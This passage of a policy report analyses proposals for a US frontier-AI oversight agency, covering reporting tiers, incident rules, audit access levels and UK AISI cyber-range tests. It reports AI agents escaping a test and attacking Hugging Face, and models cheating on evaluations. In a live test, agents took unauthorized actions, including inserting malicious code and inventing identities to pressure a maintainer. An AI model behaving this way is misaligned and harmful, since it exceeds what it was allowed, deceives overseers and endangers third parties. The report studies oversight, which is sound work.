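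The CAISI+ plan would cost at least $356 million over three years, including setup. The June draft would authorize close to that, $300 million over the same period, and fees would add to it. H.R. 9363 would provide $60 million. The cost estimates date from 2025, when models were much less capable, so testing probably costs more now.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, does not mention CAISI and gives almost all the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It creates this position in a single line of its definitions section, specifying only that the secretary of commerce appoints the official. The bill has no section establishing an office, authorizes no funding, grants no special hiring power and allows only limited fees.

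The new under secretary would still have a lot to do, much of it within 180 days of the bill's passage. The job would include writing minimum requirements for safety frameworks, setting the rules for licensing private auditors, and building a confidential system for incident reports. The under secretary would also receive the full versions of documents that developers publish with redactions, and would advise the secretary on emergency orders. An under secretary who started without staff would have to hire people at ordinary federal salaries, competing with the companies the new staff would oversee.

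The method of appointment also matters, because an official appointed by the secretary alone is poorly placed to resist the secretary's pressure to go easy on a company or to punish it. The other under secretaries of commerce need Senate confirmation, and the head of the office in S. 5616 would have needed it too.

These problems may be early drafting faults that amendments could fix. Representative Trahan outlined revisions to the bill on 19 November, but no new text had appeared by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). As introduced, though, the FRONTIER Act gives its official much of the work that the June draft gave CAISI's director, but provides almost none of the means to do it.

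### The security agencies and the case for independence

Other bills would involve agencies outside the Commerce Department. Under the American AI Security Act, Commerce would write the rules but the NSA would test the models. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers, MeriTalk reported. The need for clearances is a strong reason to involve the NSA, since testing whether a model can help design a weapon may require secret knowledge. But an intelligence agency can publish little of what it finds, so the public would have to take its conclusions on trust.

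The bill by Representatives Lieu and Moran would give its shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a smaller proposal for the same department: a board that would investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. The board could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face liability because of its findings.

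Where a bill would put the agency seems to depend partly on which committee handles it. The Science Committee put its center in NIST, and the bills before the Homeland Security Committee give the work to the Department of Homeland Security. This pattern will probably continue after January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The new majority will not be able to settle the matter alone, and Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

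An agency inside a department also answers to an administration with other goals. For example, Trump announced an interagency group on AI in October 2026. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the group, and its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. A group with that task may hesitate to delay an American model.

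The government can also put pressure on companies. In June 2026, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, Axios reported. An independent agency with published rules would have given Anthropic something to appeal to. That month, Amodei released an essay and a legislative proposal on testing, and called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with statutory power to block unsafe models. The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, so the comparison is a better guide to the powers he wants than to how independent the agency should be. Of these designs, a wholly separate agency would be the best protected from pressure, but probably the slowest to build.

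### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis instead proposed that the United States set up a standards body funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government, but belonging to neither the government nor any single company. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for brokerage firms, examines the firms, and can fine them or expel them from the business. Its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, which approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and their fees pay for it. Nguyen and colleagues add that representatives of the public must outnumber those of the industry on its board.

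The AI version would also have a board with an independent majority. Hassabis told Axios that he imagined Turing Award winners, holders of computing's highest honor, serving alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The leading companies would supply most of the budget, which he says must be large enough to attract first-rate researchers and pay for large-scale testing. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security.

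Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities, including cyber and biological ones, and update the tests perhaps every quarter. It would first design tests with the companies, and later write its own and keep them secret, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass it to release a model in the American market. The body would also work with developers on serious flaws found after release, and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the dangers grew. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

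The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all welcomed the plan, understandably after a summer of improvised government interventions. Hassabis called those interventions unsustainable in the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

The essay is vague about the most important transition, from voluntary to compulsory testing. It does not say who would decide that the tests were robust enough to be compulsory, or what would happen if a company released a model that had done badly in a voluntary test. FINRA is a less helpful example here than it looks, because brokers cannot opt out of it.

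Foreign developers are another difficulty. Hassabis wants the rules to apply to models from any country, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese companies to submit theirs. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* finds only one incentive in the plan, access to the American market. That may persuade a company that sells subscriptions, but it would do little to stop one that releases its model weights for anyone to download.

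Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the version of the report in Claims Journal, the president's chief of staff was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. The SEC can supervise FINRA because it understands brokerage, but it has no comparable knowledge of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both still privately held in July.

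The administration has since taken a looser approach. The September 2026 accord left each company to hire its own auditor, although the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Five unresolved questions

Nguyen and colleagues wrote their essay in response to Hassabis and the White House plan. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so they have worked at two of the likely host agencies. They think a body like FINRA could work, but they list five questions that its designers have yet to answer.

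The first concern is independence. The closest precedent they see for companies funding their own evaluators is credit rating, where the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it. Those ratings lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A board with a public majority helps, but its members' interests can shift over time. The comparison is a little unfair to Hassabis, because a bond issuer could switch to a more generous agency and a developer facing a single standards body could not. It fits the White House accord much better.

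The authors observe that FINRA has never produced a finding that was itself a state secret, but an AI testing body soon would. Its early access to every leading model would also make it a prime target for spies. If it classified too much, it would become an intelligence agency without the protections of one. If it avoided secret subjects altogether, the country might learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary.

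The question of legitimacy concerns foreign governments as well as the American public. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept standards from a body that American companies finance.

The essay treats access and talent as a single question. Evaluators currently see a model at the company's discretion, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Even an evaluator with an independent board can still see only what the company chooses to show. Most of the people who know how to test these models work for the companies.

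The last question is how to measure AI systems reliably. Models become too capable for the existing tests, results are reported without error margins, and a system may change the week after it is certified.

The essay proposes splitting the work and its funding. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" means. The companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Any agreement would tie several years of funding to access, including to internal models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The institutions would publish unclassified ratings, give the developer confidential findings and keep the details of dangerous capabilities secret. They would certify a company's testing and monitoring processes rather than a particular model on a particular day. This design deals with the conflict of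 interest better than Hassabis's does, but it needs neutral funding, and the essay does not identify a source.

### Competing private certifiers

In a 2025 paper, Ball goes further than either and questions whether there should be a single overseer. In his scheme, the government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers, and these bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. A company that opted in and met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models, while companies that stayed out could still be sued as they can today.

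Most of Ball's reasons concern the weaknesses of government. A regulator that knows less than the companies tends to defer to them. Agencies adopt new technology slowly, but they will need it to oversee AI. Companies will hesitate to share commercial secrets with a regulator that might use them in an investigation. Congress underfunds even popular programs. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which uses outdated computer systems to enforce export controls on AI chips, despite having support from both parties. The FRONTIER Act's missing budget is further evidence of underfunding.

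He admits that interest groups would threaten any form of regulation, that competition reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, and that the American and British testing institutes managed to hire capable people.

The rating agencies are a more worrying precedent for this plan than for Hassabis's, because developers could choose their certifier and would have reason to prefer a lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government would supervise the certifiers. But the supervisors would need enough expertise to recognize a weak certifier, so the plan still faces part of the problem of staffing a regulator. Joining is also optional, and a reckless company that isn't very worried about lawsuits has little reason to join.

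Gottheimer's point about clearances applies here too. Ball partly concedes it, since his list of desirable safeguards includes giving models to the government for national security tests before release. Private certifiers could therefore take over much of an agency's routine work, but some public testing office would have to remain.

The June discussion draft borrowed the idea of licensed private auditors (independent verification organizations, or IVOs) but changed its terms. It would have required large developers to hire an IVO and protected the IVO, instead of the developer, from lawsuits.

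### The British debate

Britain already has a well-funded testing body, UK AISI, so the argument there is about its legal status. In September 2024, the government was drafting a bill to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which would operate at some distance from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper drawn up with people from industry, universities and civil society, supported establishing AISI in law but opposed making it a regulator. The paper argued that developers cooperate with AISI because they regard it as a neutral technical body, and that enforcement powers would put that at risk.

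The Tony Blair Institute suggested copying the National Data Guardian, a health-data adviser with statutory independence that issues guidance and leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner's Office. It warned that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was supposed to become independent, never did and lost effectiveness as a result. It thought that a separate regulator for frontier AI might eventually be necessary, and that ministers could hold interim powers.

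The paper criticised the government for allocating £400 million to the institute up to the end of the decade but £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI, even though those regulators were the ones responsible for bias and privacy. This criticism also bears on the American argument over narrow mandates.

More than two years later, UK AISI is still part of its government department and has no statutory powers.

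## What would the agency be told first?

Most designs start by giving the agency information, because officials cannot write sensible rules for a technology they know little about. LawAI, a legal research group, complained in a commentary on the June 2026 discussion draft that events had apparently caught the government by surprise, and that officials had then scrambled to restrain one company using legal powers that were never designed for frontier AI.

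Reporting can also start while experts still disagree about the dangers. To require a report, an official only needs to believe that the developer knows something useful, and doesn't have to decide that a model is unsafe, as they would before ordering a change to it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that reducing this disagreement is arguably the main job of frontier regulation for now.

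### The 2024 design

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out an early version of the package. Incident databases at the time recorded harm that released systems had already caused, and the paper also called for warnings before harm occurred.

They divided the information by who should receive it. Only governments would see how developers build their models, including the design, data and computation of current and planned training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, evidence of dangerous skills, descriptions of safeguards and reports of incidents, including near misses, in which harm could have occurred but did not. A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own.

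Kolt and colleagues also warned that a duty to disclose test results may discourage thorough testing, since a company cannot report a danger it never looked for. They suggested that a compulsory reporting scheme should protect companies from legal liability for taking part and penalize negligent or deliberate misreporting.

American legislators have since adopted much of this design. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act all provide for confidential reports to government, incident reports, summaries of risk assessments and fines. But the reporting section of the FRONTIER Act neither provides for developers to share information with each other nor protects them from liability. It also doesn't require them to give notice of a planned training run, which would give officials their earliest warning. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on training above 10<sup>26</sup>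 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Who would have to report

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would sort developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

| Tier | Threshold | Duties added at this tier |
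|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A public report on each new or substantially modified model it releases; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Registration; a published safety framework; an annual audit of whether it follows the framework; summaries of internal-use risk every three months |
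| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in the past 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's safety practices are adequate |

Suppose three independent companies have each trained a model above the compute threshold. Over the past three years, Developer A has earned nothing and spent $3 billion on AI development. Developer B has earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion, and Developer C has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion.

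C is a very large developer, so it has every duty in the table. B is a large developer, so it has every duty except the IVO assessment. A has spent more than twice as much as B but has far fewer duties, because a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a higher tier. A only has to report incidents and, when it releases a model, publish a report. If it never releases one, the government would hear from it only after something had gone wrong, and A would not appear on any register that might prompt an official to ask about it.

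The bill counts the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, so a rich parent company could push a developer like A into a higher tier. But it defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading a directly owned subsidiary might not count.

ARI would have a single tier, with the same compute threshold and a test of $100 million spent on training in the past year. If the three companies spread their spending evenly, A spends $1 billion a year on AI development, B $400 million and C $4 billion. Training is only part of that, so A would pass the spending test if training made up at least 10% of its total, B if it made up 25%, and C if it made up 2.5%. A and C would almost certainly qualify, and B probably would. Any company that qualified would owe the full set of duties, including government examinations.

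ARI's approach makes more sense for A because a lack of revenue does not make a model safer. A revenue test can exempt start-ups that could not afford to comply, but a company that has spent $3 billion does not need that exemption.

The June discussion draft relied on revenue even more heavily. It covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) takes this group to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Of the three invented companies, only C would have qualified. Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer of very large models that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A would therefore qualify in any year its research spending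 exceeded $1 billion, whatever its revenue.

### Regulating models or companies

Ball (who also proposed the competing private certifiers) and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should base its thresholds mainly on measures of the company, such as revenue or spending, rather than on the compute used for a model.

Part of their case is that training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Such a model performs better when it has more time to think, but a training threshold does not count the computation used for that thinking. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

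More efficient training has a similar effect. If developers halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, matching a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> in three years, an eighth of the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more companies cross the threshold with models that were no longer remarkable. The law would then miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones.

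The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to consider such efficiency gains when setting the threshold, which is awkward because the bill only lets the under secretary raise it.

Computation is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count failed training runs, the generation of artificial training data, or learning that continues after release. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the answers that kept its model below it. The FRONTIER Act settles one such question by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of improving a model after its initial training.

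A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, but then a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

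Some risks also do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's monitoring. A capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons could become more dangerous when working with a weaker model that had it. Rules for the company could cover its security, its staff and the way its models interact, which rules for individual models would miss.

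Spending is a proxy too. A small team that found a much cheaper way to train a powerful model could spend well below $1 billion, though a compute threshold might still cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a mixed law, in which a model's properties decide who is covered but the duties apply to the whole company. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. Its main weakness is that its financial tests can exempt a developer from duties that the developer's model would seem to justify.

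### Registration, frameworks and new models

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a statement and paying a fee. The rule would take effect a year after the bill became law or 90 days after the company became a large developer, whichever was later. The statement would list the company's names, its American offices, three contacts and its owners. A private company would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A listed company would only have to name an owner with at least 50%, and many listed companies have no such owner.

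The register would show the government who builds frontier models, and could reveal a foreign investor in a private company. It would not show what a company was training or how much computation the company had. It also would not include A. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion.

A large developer must define, in its safety framework, the thresholds at which it treats a model as potentially catastrophic, and describe how it tests whether a model reaches them, protects its weights and responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any major change within 30 days. The agency could compare the frameworks to see which company had the loosest thresholds, and then use its rulemaking power to raise the minimum standard.

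ARI would demand more detail in five areas: weapons, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. In each, the developer would have to explain why its tests are sufficient, which results would trigger a response, and at what point it would notify the federal government. The last requirement is especially useful because it commits the developer in advance to reporting warning signs before an accident happens.

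A framework doesn't show whether the staff follow it. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit would check this, but the bill seems to contradict itself on how much of the audit's results the government would see. It sends the under secretary a redacted audit report, yet elsewhere it requires an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions.

The report on a new model covers its intended uses, any restrictions, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and how far outsiders took part in those assessments. Kolt and colleagues had also wanted it to include the code and data behind the tests, so that experts could look for mistakes. Without them, the agency cannot easily check the developer's conclusions.

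Developers may publish this report on the day of release, which gives the government no time to react. The report may also leave out risk assessments, its most important part, because the bill requires only those that a company carried out under its safety framework, and a company like A does not need a framework. On a plain reading of the bill, A could list its model's languages and release date without publishing any test of the model's dangers.

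### Incident reports

The June draft, the FRONTIER Act and Representatives Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would all require incident reports, but on different terms.

| Text | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | Unauthorized access to weights, failed safeguards, loss of control | 15 days | CAISI and state regulators |
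| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | Unauthorized access to weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, dangerous deception of the developer | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The under secretary and any state attorney general who opts in; law enforcement in the 24-hour cases |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill, July 2026) | Covered incidents outside structured testing | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security |

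The July bill is stricter about timing. The 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A report that early will often be incomplete, so the bill lets the developer amend it. Each day of delay is a separate violation with a fine of up to $1 million, so a company that concealed an incident for 30 days past the deadline could owe up to $30 million.

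The June draft's reporting triggers included the failure of measures to reduce risk, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. This could have covered a near miss, such as a safeguard that broke down before anyone exploited it. The FRONTIER Act dropped this trigger, but three of its four triggers do not require actual harm. By contrast, the state laws do not require a developer to report stolen weights or a loss of control until someone is hurt.

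The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, although the bill does not define the term. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward on 21 July. Whether a 72-hour rule would have produced a report sooner depends on when OpenAI's staff first had reason to suspect their own models.

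The Kill Switch Act might not have required any report of the breach, even though its sponsors cited the breach when they introduced the bill. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, Broadband Breakfast reported. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

The FRONTIER Act requires companies to report incidents but gives the under secretary no power to investigate them. A company has to state the date, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The under secretary must review the report but cannot, as an accident investigator could, demand the logs, question the engineers or inspect the system. If OpenAI had reported that its agents had escaped from a test, officials would have had no right to find out how many agents took part or what they had told each other.

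Existing law could partly meet this objection. The under secretary may add to what a report must contain by regulation, and could use that power to ask for logs. The attorney general could sue a company for breaking the reporting rules and obtain documents during the case, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation. At a very large developer, an IVO would also have access to records and staff. The gap is therefore widest at the smaller developers, which have no IVO.

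Members of the public, including a company's own employees, could also submit reports. But the bill omits the June draft's protection against retaliation, so an employee who reported a concealed incident could lose their job for it.

Even with honest reporting, the agency could not tell from the reports alone whether a fall in reported escapes meant that models had become safer or that they had become better at escaping unnoticed.

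### Models used only inside the company

At least every three months, a large developer would send the under secretary a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It could propose a different schedule, but the under secretary would have to agree. The agency would learn whether the company considered its internal models dangerous, but not necessarily what the models could do, what work they did or how closely anyone supervised them.

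Three months is also a long time between summaries. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and attacked Hugging Face in July, so the whole episode could have happened between two summaries.

ARI proposes separate filings on one internal use, the automation of AI research and development, for several reasons. Faster research could speed up every other danger and outpace the government's updates to its standards. Human oversight also tends to shrink as automation grows, so the reporting would be harder to set up later. Finally, companies hold the evidence on whether AI systems can accelerate their own development or will stall, and they have reasons to keep it private.

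Covered developers would file reports every quarter on four categories of activity. ARI wants the reports to be based on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computation that AI systems use for autonomous work in each category. A company's own estimate of how many researchers its AI systems replace would only supplement those figures.

The filings would also describe human review. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a company's code in a day and its engineers examine 100 of them. The company would report a review rate of 1%, which an auditor could check against the company's logs. The company would also have to report whether people can step in before the agents' work enters the wider research process, and whether they have enough time and information to judge it.

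Between quarterly filings, a developer would have to report any material change in its research automation within four business days of discovering it. ARI modeled this arrangement on the quarterly and event-driven reports that listed companies file with the SEC, but does not specify how large a change must be to count as material. A company could disagree in good faith with the regulator about whether a rise in autonomous computation from 20% to 30% qualified.

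Another limitation is that the measures track how much work AI systems do, not how much progress results. A company could devote most of its computation to autonomous experiments and learn little, or use a small share for them and make a breakthrough. The numbers would be most useful as a reason to investigate further. ARI's regulator could then examine the company or send an accredited IVO to inspect the internal records behind a filing.

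The filings would be confidential, except for a public summary of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight. A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements but not for a truthful disclosure alone. This protection would make candor less risky. It is narrower than the legal protection Kolt and colleagues suggested, since ARI would not shield the company from other lawsuits.

Some of this may be added to the FRONTIER Act. In November, Representative Trahan was revising the bill to expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarized on 1 December 2026. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

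## How would it gain detailed technical access?

A developer's report contains what the company knows and is willing to write down. To check it, an agency needs evidence that the developer did not prepare, such as the model's answers, the training records or interviews with engineers. There are roughly six levels of access. Deeper levels let the agency answer more questions, but a leak would do more harm.

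### Six levels of access

Public documents, such as safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, show what each company has promised and how its promises compare with its rivals', but not whether it keeps them. Publishing these documents carries little risk, though a detailed description of a safeguard can help someone get around it.

Unredacted documents let an agency judge whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusions. If a company concludes that its model would give little help to someone building a weapon, officials could see which questions the company asked and how the model answered. They would still see only the tests the company chose to run. A leak at this level of access could give attackers a list of weaknesses the company has not yet fixed.

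An agency can produce its own evidence by querying a released model. Researchers call this black-box access because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least this much access, since the answers come from the actual system rather than a description of it. An auditor can also repeat a query thousands of times with small changes, which is impossible with a human decision-maker. But queries cannot show whether a model that refuses a task, such as writing an attack program, lacks the ability or is blocked by a safeguard. Testing also reveals the agency's questions to the developer, which could train its next model on them.

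Access to an unreleased model, or to one with its refusals and filters removed, largely resolves that ambiguity. It shows what someone who defeated the safeguards could obtain, and testing before release leaves the company time to act on the result. It does not explain why the model behaves as it does, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently. The agency also takes on the risk of running a model with fewer restraints than the public version.

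Access to the model's weights, code, training data and logs allows closer study. With the weights, testers can train the model a little further to bring out skills it does not normally display, and they can examine the calculations behind an answer. The training data can show whether the model had already seen the answers to a test, and logs can show what agents inside the company have done. None of this shows whether managers act on what they learn. This access also adds a risk of theft, since a thief who had the code and data as well as the weights could come close to rebuilding the model.

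Examiners can interview staff and visit the company's offices to find out whether engineers follow the safety framework, whether a manager overruled the safety team and which tests the company skipped. These methods won't uncover a danger that nobody at the company has noticed. Examiners who spend months at a company also learn its trade secrets, and they may grow close to the people they examine or leave to work for a competitor.

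An outsider can have some of the deeper kinds of access to a model but lack a simpler one, such as the ability to query it. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach could reconstruct what OpenAI's internal model had done, but without query access they could not test what else it might do.

### Does deeper access find more?

The best-known argument for going beyond queries is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., January 2024). The paper observed that recent audits of leading systems had relied mainly on queries, and it described two further kinds of access.

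White-box access covers the inner workings of the model: its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients (measures of how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output). Gradients make attacks stronger because a tester can use them to calculate which changes push the model toward answering. A tester limited to queries has to guess which wording will defeat a safeguard.

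Outside-the-box access covers the company's code, data, documentation and internal test results. With these, auditors can examine how the company built the model and aim their own tests at likely weak points. Casper and colleagues concluded that outside-the-box access and white-box access, which covers the model's internals, both allow substantially more scrutiny than queries alone. They also concluded that auditors should disclose what access they had so that readers can interpret the results.

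This argument about what auditors could do with more access is convincing within its scope, but it is not an experiment comparing how many faults two teams find when they audit the same model with different levels of access.

Later work has moved from whether auditors need more access to how much confidence each level of access can support. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers this question for a company's own auditors. It uses Homewood and colleagues' classification of information as structural, procedural, operational or technical. Structural information, such as who is responsible for what, is often close to public and carries little security risk. Technical information carries the most risk, but without it auditors cannot vouch for the model at all. If access to procedural and operational information is restricted, auditors may be able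 to confirm what a policy is meant to do but not whether it works.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. The paper recommends AAL-1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

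At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organizationally feasible yet. If they are right, a law passed now could force a company to open its records but could not guarantee that auditors would detect a determined effort to mislead them. Some of the authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from a market in audits, which makes their caution about the upper levels more credible.

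According to UK AISI's summaries of its own research, it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and raising the limit on computation during a test changed how capable a model appeared. An agency that received only the final scores could not tell whether a model had solved a problem or cheated, or whether it would have succeeded with more computation.

### Testing with the safeguards off

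UK AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for hacking exercises), with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it.

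Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, with protections including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that detects attacks on individual machines. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login details. It was told only to obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research section.

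| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides trying known attacks, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

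A misconfigured router made the task easier than the designers intended. It let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. UK AISI called this "assumed compromise", according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results therefore show what the models can do once inside the network, but not whether they could break in from outside. The next version of the range will test models starting from both positions.

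The simulation was also easier than a well-run company's network because it had no security team watching for intruders, a standard Windows password protection was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onward. However, UK AISI regards the results as a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

Even with these limits, the test provided evidence that documents could not. One way a model can meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber abilities is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. After preliminary tests, the company could not rule this out for Astra. UK AISI's test comes close to that definition, so a government body was able to check a company's risk rating with its own evidence.

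It needed only the ability to run the model without its safeguards, not the weights or the training data. At the median cost per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs would have cost about $2,000 in total, so most of the effort lay in designing the test. The safeguards were off in every run, so the results cannot show how well the public version resists misuse. An agency would have to repeat the test with the safeguards on to find that out.

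Good testers can also disagree. In September, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). In UK AISI's range, the same model succeeded in every completed run. The targets were different, and the router error may explain part of the difference in results, but an agency that had relied on only one evaluator might have reached the wrong conclusion.

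The institute had good reason to run these tests with the internet off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes another cyber test, in July, in which agents acted against real people and organizations. The institute had given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters, both common practice. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

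In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI stopped the tests within an hour of its security alert and found no resulting harm, but the activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It has since begun adding it and tightening limits on internet access.

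By September, AISI had a safer way to study this behavior. In its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the entire environment, so nothing the agent did could reach a real target. In tests before its release, and again with its cyber filters off, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Simulation removes most of the danger, but it makes it harder to know whether a model would do the same in a real network.

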